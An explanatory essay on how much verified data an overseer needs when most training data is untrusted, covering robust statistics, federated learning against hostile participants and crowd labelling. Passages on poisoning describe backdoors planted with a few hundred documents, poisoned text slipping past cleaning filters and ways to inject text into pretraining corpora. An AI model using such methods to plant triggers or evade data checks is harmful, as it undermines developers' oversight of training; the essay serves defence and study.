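# How much verified data oversight needs when most training data cannot be trusted

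## Trusted data, untrusted data and what an adversary can do

Machine-learning systems learn from more data than anyone can check. A language model trains on text from the open web, and the people who rate its answers are often paid strangers. An overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for the system's behaviour, can usually verify only a small part of this data and has to use the rest unverified. Some of the unverified data may come from an adversary, a person or program that tries to make the system learn the wrong thing. The amount of verified data the overseer needs varies by orders of magnitude, depending on what the data are used for.

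### The two sets

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers an overseer with two sets of data. The untrusted set has n points that nobody has verified. An unknown number αn of them come from the distribution the overseer wants to learn about, and the remaining (1 − α)n can be anything. The trusted set has k points that someone has checked and that do come from that distribution. The clean fraction, α, is a number between 0 and 1.

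Suppose a hospital has 100,000 chest scans with diagnoses from an outside contractor and another 200 that its own radiologists have carefully diagnosed. Then n is 100,000 and k is 200. If 70,000 of the contractor's diagnoses are honest, α is 0.7, though the hospital can't directly know this. "Untrusted" means only that nobody has checked the diagnoses. The contractor may have done everything right, in which case α is 1.

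Each point in the trusted set must be correct, and the set as a whole must be representative, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the cases the overseer wants to draw conclusions about. For example, two hundred correct diagnoses of adults provide little evidence about diagnoses of children.

Passing an automatic filter does not make a data point trusted either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to web crawlers that collect AI training data. Human annotators found defects in 66.5% of the code documents they sampled from it. A public pipeline for cleaning code datasets let through 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, because the pipeline checks the form of a file and not whether the program works.

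The dimension d, which matters only for some tasks, is the number of coordinates in whatever the overseer wants to estimate. It is 1 for an average temperature, but for an average update to a neural network it is the number of the network's parameters, which can number in the billions.

### Poisoning, backdoors and false alarms

Poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST, sort such attacks by their aim. Some make a model worse overall. For example, a spammer sends junk full of words from legitimate mail until the filter starts to block legitimate mail as well. Others change the model's output on a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the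 trigger, such as a small square of white pixels in a photograph. In "clean-label" attacks, the adversary doesn't control the labels and alters only the examples, so an overseer who checks only the labels may find nothing wrong.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of normal items that it wrongly flags as bad. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million normal documents, all of which someone has to read.

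### Adding points and replacing points

The guarantees an overseer can give depend on how much freedom the adversary has. Under additive contamination, the adversary can add any points it chooses but cannot change or remove the good points, so they remain a fair sample. Suppose ten honest reviewers give a product the scores 1 through 10, with a mean of 5.5. If the adversary adds ten scores of 10, the overall mean rises to 7.75, but the honest scores are all still there, and anyone who could pick them out could recover the mean of 5.5.

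Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects the honest scores before choosing which to replace. For example, an adversary that can replace five of the ten scores could change 1 to 5 into five 10s. The remaining honest scores, 6 to 10, have a mean of 8. An overseer who found and discarded every forged score would still overestimate the original mean by 2.5, because the remaining scores are a biased sample.

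Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, find that the difference between the two models is minor when the adversary controls a minority of the data and large when it controls most of them. In the review-score example, an adversary who can replace one of the ten scores raises the mean of the remaining honest scores only from 5.5 to 6, while one who can replace eight leaves just the 9 and the 10, with a mean of 9.5. Zhao and Wan expect real attacks to fall somewhere between the two models, because attackers do not choose their targets at random, as they in effect do in the additive model, but also rarely see all the data before they attack.

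Statisticians often work with Huber's contamination model, in which the adversary can only add points and does so without seeing the good ones (Diakonikolas and Kane, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, 2019). Other additive models let the adversary see the good points but not delete them. Strong contamination is the harshest model studied for estimation from corrupted data, according to *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022). A guarantee that holds under strong contamination therefore also holds under the additive models, but a guarantee proved for an additive model may not hold under strong contamination.

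### Why untrusted data alone cannot settle the answer

When α is one half or less, no method can guarantee a single correct answer from untrusted data alone, because of a symmetry that an example with five numbers can show.

Suppose the honest measurements are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, with a mean of 10. The adversary copies them, adds 20 to each copy and mixes in the results, which are 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32. The overseer would receive the same ten numbers if the true mean were 30, the honest measurements were 28 to 32, and the adversary had subtracted 20 from each copy. Any method has only those numbers to work from, so it behaves the same way in both cases, and no answer is close to both 10 and 30. Answering 20 is wrong by 10 in either case. The adversary also picks the size of the shift, so it can make the error as large as it likes. A shift of 2,000 forces an error of at least 1,000 in one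 of the two cases. Charikar and colleagues give this argument for α = 1/2.

Collecting more of the same data does not help. With five million measurements in each cluster, the overseer can describe both clusters very precisely but still has no basis for choosing between them. Diakonikolas and Kane make the general point that even an algorithm that learned the distribution of the samples exactly could not identify the right cluster. A smaller α lets the adversary add more false clusters. Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau (2020), in *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time*, describe a mixture of 1/α look-alike clusters set far apart. At α = 0.1, one cluster is real and nine are false.

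When more than half the data is good, a suitable estimator can limit the effect of the bad data. The ordinary mean cannot, because a single corrupted point can move it any distance, as Kamath (2024) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. The median is much more robust. If the honest side has one more measurement of 10, giving it six against the adversary's five, the median of the eleven stays between 8 and 12 wherever the adversary places its numbers. The remaining error is bounded, but more data will not remove it. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) notes that no single estimate can have a worst-case guarantee when more than half the data is bad.

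One trusted point is enough to identify the true cluster in the two-cluster example, because the clusters are far apart compared with their width. If a checked measurement is 11, the true mean is 10 and the cluster around 30 is false. If the adversary had shifted its copies by only 2, to the range from 10 to 14, a trusted 11 would fit either cluster. The overseer would then need more checked points to tell them apart, although choosing the wrong one would cause an error of only 2. Charikar and colleagues use the term "semi-verified model" for learning from a small trusted set and a large untrusted set that is partly good.

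The trick works only if the adversary has not seen the trusted points, and Zhao and Wan describe how an adversary who has seen them can defeat it. Suppose the honest data centre on 10 and the trusted points, by chance, average 11. An adversary who knows this replaces half of the honest data with its mirror image across 11, so the untrusted set has one cluster around 10 and another around 12. Both are equally far from the trusted average, so the overseer is back to answering 11, the answer the trusted points would have given alone.

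The overseer must also assume that some of the untrusted data is good. Charikar and colleagues observe that if nothing limits what the untrusted set contains, it cannot reduce the amount of trusted data that learning requires.

### What a data point can be

In the theorems, a data point is a number, a list of numbers, a loss function or a labelled item. In the oversight of AI systems, it might be a document in a training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how attackers can get text into such corpora without owning a website, by posting in public discussion areas of other people's pages. A data point might also be a preference label, which is a person's or model's judgment of which of two answers is better. In federated learning, where many machines train one model together without pooling their data, it is a gradient, the list of small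 changes to the model's parameters computed from one participant's data. Zhao and Wan treat each participant's gradient as a single point, so d is the number of parameters. A point can also be an activation, which is the pattern of numbers inside a network while it processes an input, or an answer that a model has given.

The value of α can depend greatly on what counts as one data point. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who do paid online studies to records of their 712,930 submissions. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but such use was found in only 1% of submissions. For an overseer who wants unaided human answers, α is 0.99 if each submission is a data point, but about 0.32 if each worker is a data point and a single assisted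 submission disqualifies the worker.

Whatever the unit, the theorems are about means, losses and labels. Charikar and colleagues prove their main results for means and for convex losses. A loss is a number for how badly a model fits a data point, and a convex loss is, roughly, one shaped like a single bowl, with no low points other than the bottom. The training loss of a large neural network does not have that shape. The theorems also contain nothing that corresponds to honesty or obeying instructions. Applying a theorem about means to a chatbot's behaviour is therefore an analogy, and each such use needs its own argument. For example, a backdoored model's average behaviour may look fine because the model behaves normally on almost every input, while the one behaviour that matters appears only when a trigger is present.

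### Unverified data and bad data

"Untrusted data" can describe a dataset in which almost nothing has been verified but few items are bad, or one in which most items may be bad. These two situations call for different results.

As far as anyone has measured, web text belongs to the case with few bad items. Zhang and colleagues looked for the output of known anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers build training corpora. They confirmed 564 distinct documents in the crawls of January to June 2026. They found only one such page among the more than 443 million documents they searched in FineWeb, a cleaned corpus that developers train on. These counts cover only three publicly disclosed sources, so they are a lower bound on deliberately bad text, and they exclude the ordinary errors of the web. Even so, α for this sort of poison must be very close to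 1. But some attacks need very little poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the training tokens of their largest model.

Crowd work can be trusted or untrusted data. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey with the same screening rules on two platforms. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for using a language model to write their answers. The exact figures are uncertain because each platform had only about 50 participants and the flags could not be confirmed. Some of those flagged may only have polished their own prose. But the gap is far too wide for these limitations to explain. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also came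 from closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordination. If the flags are accurate, α was 0.92 on Prolific and 0.16 on Mechanical Turk, for data that an overseer would have described in the same words. Payment records would probably not have revealed the difference. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved all 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI and a payment decision existed.

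Data from a suspect model can be worse. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a model trained on another model's paraphrases can pick up that model's preference for a particular animal, even when the paraphrases are faithful and the text has nothing to do with the animal. The effect was about as strong when the text contradicted the preference. So far, the evidence is limited to pairs that share the same underlying model. Where the effect holds, every item may carry a trace of the problem. The clean fraction could then be zero, in which case theorems that assume some of the data is honest would not apply.

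### The jobs of a trusted set

The coming sections take the jobs in this order, after which come the drawing, checking and protection of the trusted set itself:

- Estimating a quantity from both sets together. Most of the untrusted data may be bad, and the dimension d matters.
- Correcting labels. Both situations occur. An automated judge may be right most of the time, whereas *A Data Prism* (2017) and *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) deal with crowds in which hostile workers can outnumber the reliable ones.
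- Flagging anomalies. The trusted set serves as a picture of normal behaviour, and the tolerable false positive rate does more than α to determine its size.
- Finding a hidden trigger in a trained model. The typical case is a model whose training data were nearly all good.
- Removing poisoned examples, or repairing a model that has already learned from them. Most of this work also assumes that the bad examples are a small minority.

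## Estimating a quantity from both sets, and when untrusted data add nothing

The quantity to be estimated may be a single number, such as the average rating of a product, or a long list of numbers, such as the average change that a batch of examples would make to each parameter of a neural network. The simplest method is to average the k trusted points and ignore the rest of the data. If the good data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, this average has an expected squared error of at most σ²/k in each coordinate, or dσ²/k in total across d coordinates. With 50 trusted points, the bound on the total error is 0.02σ² for one coordinate and 200σ² for 10,000 coordinates. Reducing the bound for 10,000 coordinates to 0.02σ² would take 500,000 trusted points.

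The untrusted set is usually large enough to average out this noise, but the adversary may have shifted its mean. Zhao and Wan show that combining the two sets can help even when 90% of the untrusted points are bad. A theorem in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) implies that a million points, each with a 90% chance of being bad, add almost nothing to a hundred trusted ones. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the good data.

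### Using trusted data only where the untrusted data are in doubt

Suppose α is 0.1 and the untrusted set consists of ten clusters, one real and nine false. The ten cluster centres differ along at most nine directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. In every direction perpendicular to those, the centres coincide, so the mean of the untrusted set is correct whichever cluster is real. The trusted set is needed only to estimate the mean along those nine or fewer directions, even if the data have 10,000 dimensions.

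Earlier methods for federated learning did not exploit this. They compared each participant's gradient with a clean gradient in all d directions at once, and their error grew in proportion to √(d/k), as fast as that of the trusted average. Zhao and Wan instead look for the directions in doubt:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance of the untrusted points. The covariance shows in which directions the points vary most, and by how much.
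2. Check the p-th largest of these variances, where p is a number fixed in advance and larger than 8/α. If it is above a threshold c, too many directions have more variance than good data would produce, so some of the points responsible must be bad.
3. Score each point by its squared distance from the mean along the p widest directions, after rescaling each of those directions to have a variance of 1. Remove points at random, with a probability proportional to their score, and go back to the first step.
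4. When the p-th largest variance is below c, stop. Along the p widest directions, take the mean of the trusted points. Along all others, take the mean of the remaining untrusted points. The two parts together are the estimate.

The filter in the third step also removes some good points, but it removes bad ones faster. The rescaling makes the average score over all points exactly p, and Zhao and Wan prove that the average score of the good points is at most about p/2. The filter therefore removes good points at no more than about half the overall rate, and they still make up at least a fraction α/2 of the set when it stops.

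A low variance in a direction limits how far the adversary can have moved the mean in that direction. If a fraction g of the points have a mean at distance Δ from the mean of the whole set, they contribute at least gΔ² to the variance. So if the variance is at most c, Δ is at most √(c/g). With g = 0.1 and c = σ², the good points' mean is within 3.2σ of the overall mean. An adversary can still hide a shift of that size, which is why the final error contains a factor of 1/√α.

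The trusted points enter only in the last step, after the method has chosen its p directions, and the guarantee requires that the adversary has not seen them. Under additive contamination, the expected squared error is then at most

3σ²p/k + 7.5c/α,

plus a term that vanishes quickly as n grows. The first part comes from the trusted points, which now have to cover p directions and not d. The second comes from the untrusted points, and its threshold c must exceed 32σ²(1 + 2d/(αn)). Once n is well above d/α, the whole bound is of the order of σ²/α. The error itself is then of the order of σ/√α, however large d is.

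Under strong contamination, the surviving good points can vary more than the original data did, so the threshold must be larger by a factor of roughly 1/α, and the error is of the order of σ/α. Ignoring constants, when α is 0.1, the error is about 3σ under additive contamination and 10σ under strong contamination. When α is 0.01, the errors are 10σ and 100σ.

A single trusted point is enough to reach these orders of magnitude, whereas methods for list-decodable learning, which first produce a short list of answers of which at least one is accurate, need about ln(1/α) trusted points to choose among them. With more trusted points, the overseer doesn't need to know α precisely. Any p between the order of 1/α and the order of k/α works, so with k = 50, a cautious guess for α that is ten times too low does little harm.

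### What the constants do to the guarantee

An error bound "of the order of" σ²/α can have a constant so large that the bound is worse than the error from the trusted points alone. Suppose α is 0.1, d is 10,000, k is 50 and n is ten million. The trusted points alone give a squared error of 200σ², and the scaling σ²/α suggests that using the untrusted points as well would reduce it to about 10σ². But the theorem requires p to be above 80, which makes the first part of the bound 4.8σ², and c to be at least 32.6σ², which makes the second part about 2,448σ². The guaranteed squared error is therefore about 2,450σ², twelve times what the overseer would get by discarding the untrusted points.

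The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, and its proof multiplies several loose inequalities together, so the real error may be far lower. But an overseer with these numbers can't cite the theorem as proof that the untrusted data will help. For α = 0.1 and unlimited untrusted data, the guaranteed error is lower than the trusted average's error only when d is above roughly 2,400 times k, which is 120,000 coordinates for 50 trusted points.

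Large neural networks have far more parameters than that, but keeping c small then requires n to be well above d/α, which is ten billion participants for a billion parameters. With ten million participants, the guaranteed squared error is 4.8 million σ², compared with 20 million σ² for 50 trusted points alone. That is a proven gain, but only by a factor of about four, and the remaining error is enormous. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that their bounds are weak when the parameters far outnumber the participants.

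### Tests with 500 participants

The same researchers tested the method in simulated federated learning with 500 participants and 50 clean examples held by the central machine. The first task was linear regression on 50,000 artificial examples, with d from 25 to 200. They compared the method with training on the clean examples alone and with two older methods that also use clean data. One of these keeps the gradients closest to the clean gradient, and the other, Zeno, gives priority to gradients that point in the same direction as the clean one.

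With 350 hostile participants, or 70%, all the methods that used the participants' gradients did about equally well at d = 25. The new method did better than the others at d = 50, and from d = 100 upwards it was the only one of them that reached a reasonable answer. With 150 hostile participants, they all worked, and the new method was somewhat better.

The second task was to recognise handwritten MNIST digits with a small network of 32 hidden units and 50 clean images. With 70% of participants hostile, the method that keeps the closest gradients failed to pick up the right signal in the first ten rounds. Zeno did much better, and the new method did better still. The older methods had scored higher in their own papers, which used much larger clean sets.

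These results are better than the theory guarantees. At d = 200 with 70% hostile participants, the theorem guarantees only a squared error below about 31σ² in each gradient estimate, while using the 50 clean examples alone gives a squared error of at most 4σ². Here σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient.

The attack in the regression experiments was mild, however. The hostile participants sent random noise centred on zero, which largely cancels when many gradients are averaged. A plain average of all 500 gradients would have pointed in nearly the right direction, though it would have been only about 30% as long as the true gradient. Zhao and Wan did not include a plain average in their comparison. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method can find a weak signal in a lot of noise with few clean examples, but weak evidence about how it would perform against a coordinated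 attack, such as one that sends nine plausible false clusters.

A further theorem covers complete training runs, assuming a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Under additive contamination, the final error in the parameters is of the order of (σ/√α)(1/√k + 1/√m), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of examples each participant holds. Larger m makes the honest gradients agree more closely, so the adversary's gradients are easier to distinguish from them. The trusted set must contain at least 2 ln(nT/δ) examples, where T is the number of rounds and δ the allowed chance of failure. With 500 participants, 100 rounds and δ = 5%, the minimum is 28 examples.

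Zhao and Wan's analysis assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. They expect it to extend to other losses but do not show this. A small error in the average gradient also does not rule out a backdoor. The bound limits only the size of the error, so an adversary could put all of it in the one direction that plants a trigger.

### How few trusted points are too few

Zhao and Wan also state a lower bound, meaning a limit that applies to every possible method. If

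k ≤ ln(d/4) / (2α(ln(2/α) + 1)),

then, with a probability of about one half, any method is wrong by at least σ/√(2α) under additive contamination and σ/(√2·α) under strong contamination. For α = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the formula gives 9.8. With fewer than about ten trusted points, no method could then reliably beat an error of 2.2σ. For d = 10⁹ the figure is about 24. If this is right, the minimum number of trusted points grows very slowly with the size of the model.

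But the published proof does not support figures as high as ten and 24. It uses a puzzle in which the true mean is zero in every coordinate except one, which the overseer must find. In every good point, this special coordinate has a fixed positive value. Each other coordinate has the same value with probability α/2, its negative with probability α/2, and is otherwise zero. The adversary adds points until the untrusted set looks the same whichever coordinate is special, so only the trusted points help identify it.

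At α = 0.1, the first trusted point has the positive value in the special coordinate and in about 5% of the others, which narrows 10,000 candidates to about 500. The second narrows them to about 25, and the third leaves the true candidate and about one false one. Four trusted points almost always solve the puzzle, so the puzzle is not evidence that ten are needed.

The mistake is in a step that bounds the information in one trusted point by α(ln(2/α) + 1), or 0.4 in this example. The correct value is about ln(2/α), or 3.0. After that correction, the argument works only up to k = ln(d/4) / (2 ln(2/α)), which is about 1 for d = 10,000 and 3 for d = 10⁹. A trusted point reveals even more in the puzzle for strong contamination. At α = 0.1, 95% of good points have the telltale value only in the special coordinate, so one trusted point is usually enough to identify that coordinate.

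There is better support for the claim that errors of order σ/√α are unavoidable in high dimensions when there are very few trusted points. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) proves that, if the overseer knows only that the good data have bounded variance, no reasonably short list of candidate answers is guaranteed to include one with a smaller error. A method that did better with, say, three trusted points would contradict this result, because one could run it many times, each time treating three random untrusted points as trusted. After about (1/α)³ runs, or 1,000 at α = 0.1, one of the triples would probably be entirely good, and the answers would form a short list that includes an accurate one. Charikar and colleagues point out that problems with a trusted set and problems with a list can be converted into each other in this way.

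The limit is lower if the overseer knows that extreme values are rare among the good data. The same 2017 paper shows that the limit falls to the order of α^(−1/4) when the fourth moments are bounded, and for Gaussian data it is √ln(1/α). At α = 0.001, ignoring constants, the error is 32σ with bounded variance, 5.6σ with bounded fourth moments and 2.6σ with Gaussian data. Even in the Gaussian case, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) finds that going below the limit requires a list that grows exponentially as the target error shrinks.

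### When every point has a known chance of being bad

An overseer often knows more than the overall fraction of clean data. For example, it may know from records that some labels came from a careful contractor and others from an anonymous website. In the model of Chaudhuri and colleagues, each point has its own known probability λ of being corrupted, with λ = 0 for trusted points. The adversary may see the clean data and which points it controls before choosing new values for those points. The overseer needs to know the probabilities only to within a constant factor, and upper estimates are enough.

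Their clearest result is for bounded data, where every point lies within a distance r of a known centre. Ratings from 1 to 10 are an example, with r = 4.5. The smallest expected squared error that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

r² · min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of points whose corruption probability is at most t. A simple method achieves it: choose a cutoff t, discard every point above it and average the rest. The term 1/N(t) is the ordinary noise of an average. The term t² is the damage from the adversary, which controls up to a share t of the points and can shift the average by an amount proportional to t. A higher cutoff lets in more data and more damage, and the best cutoff balances them.

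Suppose an overseer has 100 trusted ratings and a million others that each have a 90% chance of being corrupted. The formula gives 0.01r² with the trusted ratings alone and 0.81r² with all the ratings. The million ratings therefore add nothing, and collecting a billion more would not help.

If the chance of corruption is only 5%, using all the ratings gives a squared error of 0.0025r², a quarter of that from the trusted ratings alone, so adding the million ratings helps. They stop helping much once the trusted set reaches 400, because the trusted ratings alone then give the same error, r²/400. When untrusted data are plentiful and share a corruption rate λ, the break-even size of the trusted set is k ≈ 1/λ².

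The overseer can combine both sets. If the trusted average has a squared error of r²/k and the untrusted average a squared error of r²λ², the best weighted combination has a squared error of r²/(k + 1/λ²). An unlimited supply of untrusted data therefore reduces the error as much as about 1/λ² extra trusted points would, whatever the size of the trusted set.

| Corruption rate λ | Trusted points that unlimited untrusted data can replace |
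|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 400 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1.2 |

Xu and Malkin's comparison of survey platforms gives an example. If their flags are right, and a flagged answer to a rating question can be arbitrarily misleading, then λ would be 8% for Prolific, and any number of its answers would be worth about 156 verified ones. For Mechanical Turk, λ would be about 84%, and any number of answers would be worth between one and two verified ones.

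These figures are approximate. If the true mean lies near the edge of the allowed range, a corrupted point can be as far as 2r from it, which raises the squared damage to as much as 4r²λ² and moves the break-even point at a 5% corruption rate from 400 towards 100. The rule is a good guide to whether an overseer needs dozens, hundreds or thousands of trusted points, but it is too rough to separate 150 from 300.

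The overseer also has to know λ. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating it from a source's past performance. A fresh audit can also bound it with relatively few checks. If someone checks 59 randomly chosen points from a source and finds nothing wrong, the corruption rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, and data from that source can then stand in for up to 400 trusted points. The audit does not cover points the source supplies afterwards, and an adversary could behave well until it is over.

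A coin example shows why heavily corrupted data are useless here. Suppose a coin lands heads either 45% or 55% of the time, and the overseer wants to know which. An adversary who controls one flip in eleven can change those flips so that the record shows exactly 50% heads in both cases. Even a million such flips then carry no information about the coin. Only flips that the adversary is less likely to control can help. The proof that no method beats the formula generalizes this example.

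### Why high dimension changes the answer

Zhao and Wan's method would gain nothing from the untrusted data in the coin example either. The data vary in only one direction, and that direction is the one in doubt, so the method would take its answer from the trusted set.

Their result for 90% bad data depends on the trusted average being inaccurate, which happens only when the good data vary in a great many directions. They assume a variance of at most σ² in each direction, so the total over all d directions can be as high as dσ², and all of it contributes to the trusted average's error. If the good data instead lie in a ball of radius r, their total variance is at most r² in any number of dimensions. The trusted average is then already accurate to r²/k, so the untrusted data can improve it only a little.

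Either result can apply to the same data, depending on what the overseer knows. Suppose the 100 trusted points and the million points at 90% corruption lie in a ball of radius r in 10,000 dimensions. If the overseer knows only this, the best guarantee is of the order of 0.01r², from the trusted points alone. If the overseer also knows that the good data vary by about the same amount in every direction, then σ² is at most r²/10,000, and the scaling σ²/α gives 0.001r², which is ten times better. The extra knowledge rules out the coin-like case, in which the good data vary along one line and the adversary can hide a large shift there.

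Heavily corrupted data can help an overseer who has good reason to believe that the good data have small variance in each direction, and whose trusted set is small compared with the dimension. According to the scaling, the number of trusted points, k, must be below αd, which is 1,000 for α = 0.1 and d = 10,000. With the theorem's actual constants and ten million untrusted points, the guarantee is an improvement only for k up to 3. The threshold for a real dataset is probably somewhere between these two values, but nobody has measured it. Heavily corrupted data don't provide this benefit when estimating a single number, such as an average rating or a failure rate, and the 1/λ² rule applies.

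No one yet has a complete answer for data that are both high-dimensional and of mixed quality. For Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in every direction, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that a cutoff method achieves a squared error of the order of

min over t of (d/N(t) + t²).

Their lower bound on the squared error is √d times smaller than what their method achieves, so at d = 10,000 the best possible squared error could be a hundred times smaller. Their results for linear regression have the same gap.

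They doubt that either bound is right in general. When all points have the same corruption rate, the lower bound is too low, because a sharper argument gives a higher one. When there are a few trusted points and a mass of bad ones, the upper bound is too high. With 50 trusted points it grows without limit as d increases, while Charikar and colleagues and later authors have methods whose error does not depend on d. A method that gives doubtful points less weight instead of discarding them might close the gap between the bounds. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' simulations, with bounded data and with Gaussian data in one dimension, reweighting was at most marginally better than a cutoff. The gap still seems to be open.

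The Gaussian result is also far from practical use. With the constants in its proof, it applies only to datasets with at least 432,450 sufficiently clean points per coordinate, or more than four billion points for d = 10,000. The method also uses the Tukey median, roughly the point deepest inside the data, which takes too long to compute in high dimensions.

### The value of knowing where a point came from

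A cutoff on corruption rates works only if the overseer can tell which points are above it. Suppose 500 ratings come from a source that is never corrupted, and another 500 from a source with a 90% corruption rate. If the ratings are labeled by source, the overseer keeps the first 500 and has a squared error of about 0.002r². If the ratings are mixed together without labels, each one has a 45% chance of being corrupted, and the squared error is about 0.2r², a hundred times larger. More ratings from the same mixture would not reduce it.

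When no source is misleading, more data can make up for missing source labels. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) studies a yes-or-no question that many sources answer. Some sources are reliable and others are pure noise, but none is more likely to be wrong than right overall. The overseer knows the mix of sources in advance. The paper compares an overseer who sees where each answer came from with one who sees only the answers.

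The comparison depends on how informative the average answer is. Let x be the probability that an answer is correct when the truth is no, y the probability that it is correct when the truth is yes, and ε = x + y − 1. Then ε is 0 if the answers are coin flips and 1 if they are always right. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, for large samples, an overseer without source labels needs at most 2 ln(1 − ε)/ln(1 − ε²) times as many answers as one who has them. For small ε this is about 2/ε. The formula gives a factor of 4.8 when the average answer is right 75% of the time and 101 when it is right 51% of the time. The paper's text gives 8 and 200 for these cases, which do not match its formula.

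The worst case is a few excellent sources among many useless ones. Suppose 2% of reviewers always answer correctly and the rest flip a coin, so that the average answer is right 51% of the time. An overseer who can recognise the excellent reviewers needs only one of their answers, so collecting about 194 answers gives a 99% chance of being right, including the chance of guessing correctly if none came from an excellent reviewer. If the overseer can't recognise them, it has to go with the majority and needs about 13,500 answers for the same confidence.

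That exchange rate has no limit when some sources mislead. If half of the sources always give the right answer and half always give the wrong one, a single labelled answer is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. Unlabelled answers split evenly between yes and no, however many the overseer collects, so they can't show which is right.

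## Correcting untrusted labels and automated judges

Sometimes the items in a dataset are genuine and only their labels are in doubt. The hospital in the first section has real scans with uncertain diagnoses, and a company testing a chatbot may have thousands of real answers graded by another AI model. The trusted set then consists of labels that an expert has checked. How many checked labels are needed depends largely on whether the other labels come from a crowd, whose members can contradict each other, or from a single automated judge.

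### Crowds with a hostile majority

In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant consider n yes-or-no facts. Each evaluator rates r of them, picked at random. A share α of the evaluators are good, which means that they get each item wrong independently with probability p. The others can answer as they like and can collude. The overseer also knows the true answers to k random facts. Given enough evaluators, the overseer can recover nearly all n facts if

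α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

For r = 10 and p = 0, the threshold is 1/1,024, so the method tolerates about a thousand hostile evaluators for every good one. If good evaluators err 10% of the time (p = 0.1), the threshold rises to about 1/357.

The case r = 2 shows where the formula comes from. Two facts have four possible pairs of answers. If 30% of the evaluators who rated both facts are good and make no mistakes, the true pair gets at least 30% of the votes. The other three pairs split at most 70%, so at least one of them gets less than 25%, and the overseer can rule it out. If only 25% of evaluators are good, the hostile ones can vote so that every pair gets exactly 25%, and the votes then contain no information. With r facts there are 2^r combinations, and the true one gets at least α(1 − p)^r of the votes. That share must exceed 1/2^r to guarantee that the overseer can rule out a combination.

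Each ruled-out pair links two facts. If "yes, no" is impossible for facts A and B, then a yes for A implies a yes for B. For every fact, one of its two answers would settle at least half of the other facts in this way. The overseer first guesses that every fact has the other answer, and checks this guess on a random sample of trusted facts. If the guess matches the whole sample, it is right for nearly all facts. If a trusted fact contradicts the guess, the true answer to that fact settles at least half of the others, and the overseer repeats the procedure on the facts that are still unsettled.

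The number of trusted facts doesn't depend on n, but it does depend on α, because a smaller α requires a larger r. The table gives orders of magnitude for 1,000 facts, assuming the good evaluators are perfect and allowing at most 10% wrong answers and a 5% chance of failure.

| Facts per evaluator (r) | Good share must exceed | Evaluators needed | Trusted facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 10⁶ | 80 |
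| 3 | 12.5% | 10⁹ | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10³⁰ | 260 |

The obstacle is the number of evaluators, since every group of r facts needs ratings from many of them. For r = 10 there are not enough people on Earth, so the famous 1/1,024 figure is an information-theoretic result that can't be applied in practice. The trusted counts in the table also assume a slow search through the possible answers. Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm needs on the order of 4^r trusted facts divided by the error share, which is about 500 for r = 2 but tens of millions for r = 10.

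Two further limits apply even when r is small. First, an adversary can still keep one particular fact in doubt. If the votes rule out only "no, no" for every pair, at most one fact is a no, but it could be any of them, and finding it would require checking a large part of the n facts. Second, good evaluators must err independently. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* cites a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. When honest people share a mistake like that, the true combination may get hardly any votes.

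### Using trusted labels to remove bad workers

In *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen use trusted labels to test crowd workers so that they can learn a classifier, a rule for labeling new items. A share α of the workers are good, which means they mislabel any item with probability at most η. The overseer can ask a trusted expert to label any item.

If α is 0.2 and the good workers never err, hostile workers can make up at most 80% of the votes on an item. A larger majority must include good workers, so it must be right. To allow for sampling error, the algorithm accepts only majorities of at least 95%. Otherwise, the algorithm asks the expert, removes every worker who gave the wrong answer and starts again. Hostile workers must therefore either label correctly or be caught. If they all give the same wrong answer, one label from the expert removes all of them.

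Their best strategy is to lose as few members as possible each time. With perfect good workers, the algorithm's update rule lowers 1/α by at least 1/8 for every trusted label, and the pruning stops once α reaches 0.7. The number of trusted labels is then at most 8(1/α − 1/0.7), rounded up:

- 29 labels for α = 0.2
- 69 labels for α = 0.1
- 789 labels for α = 0.01

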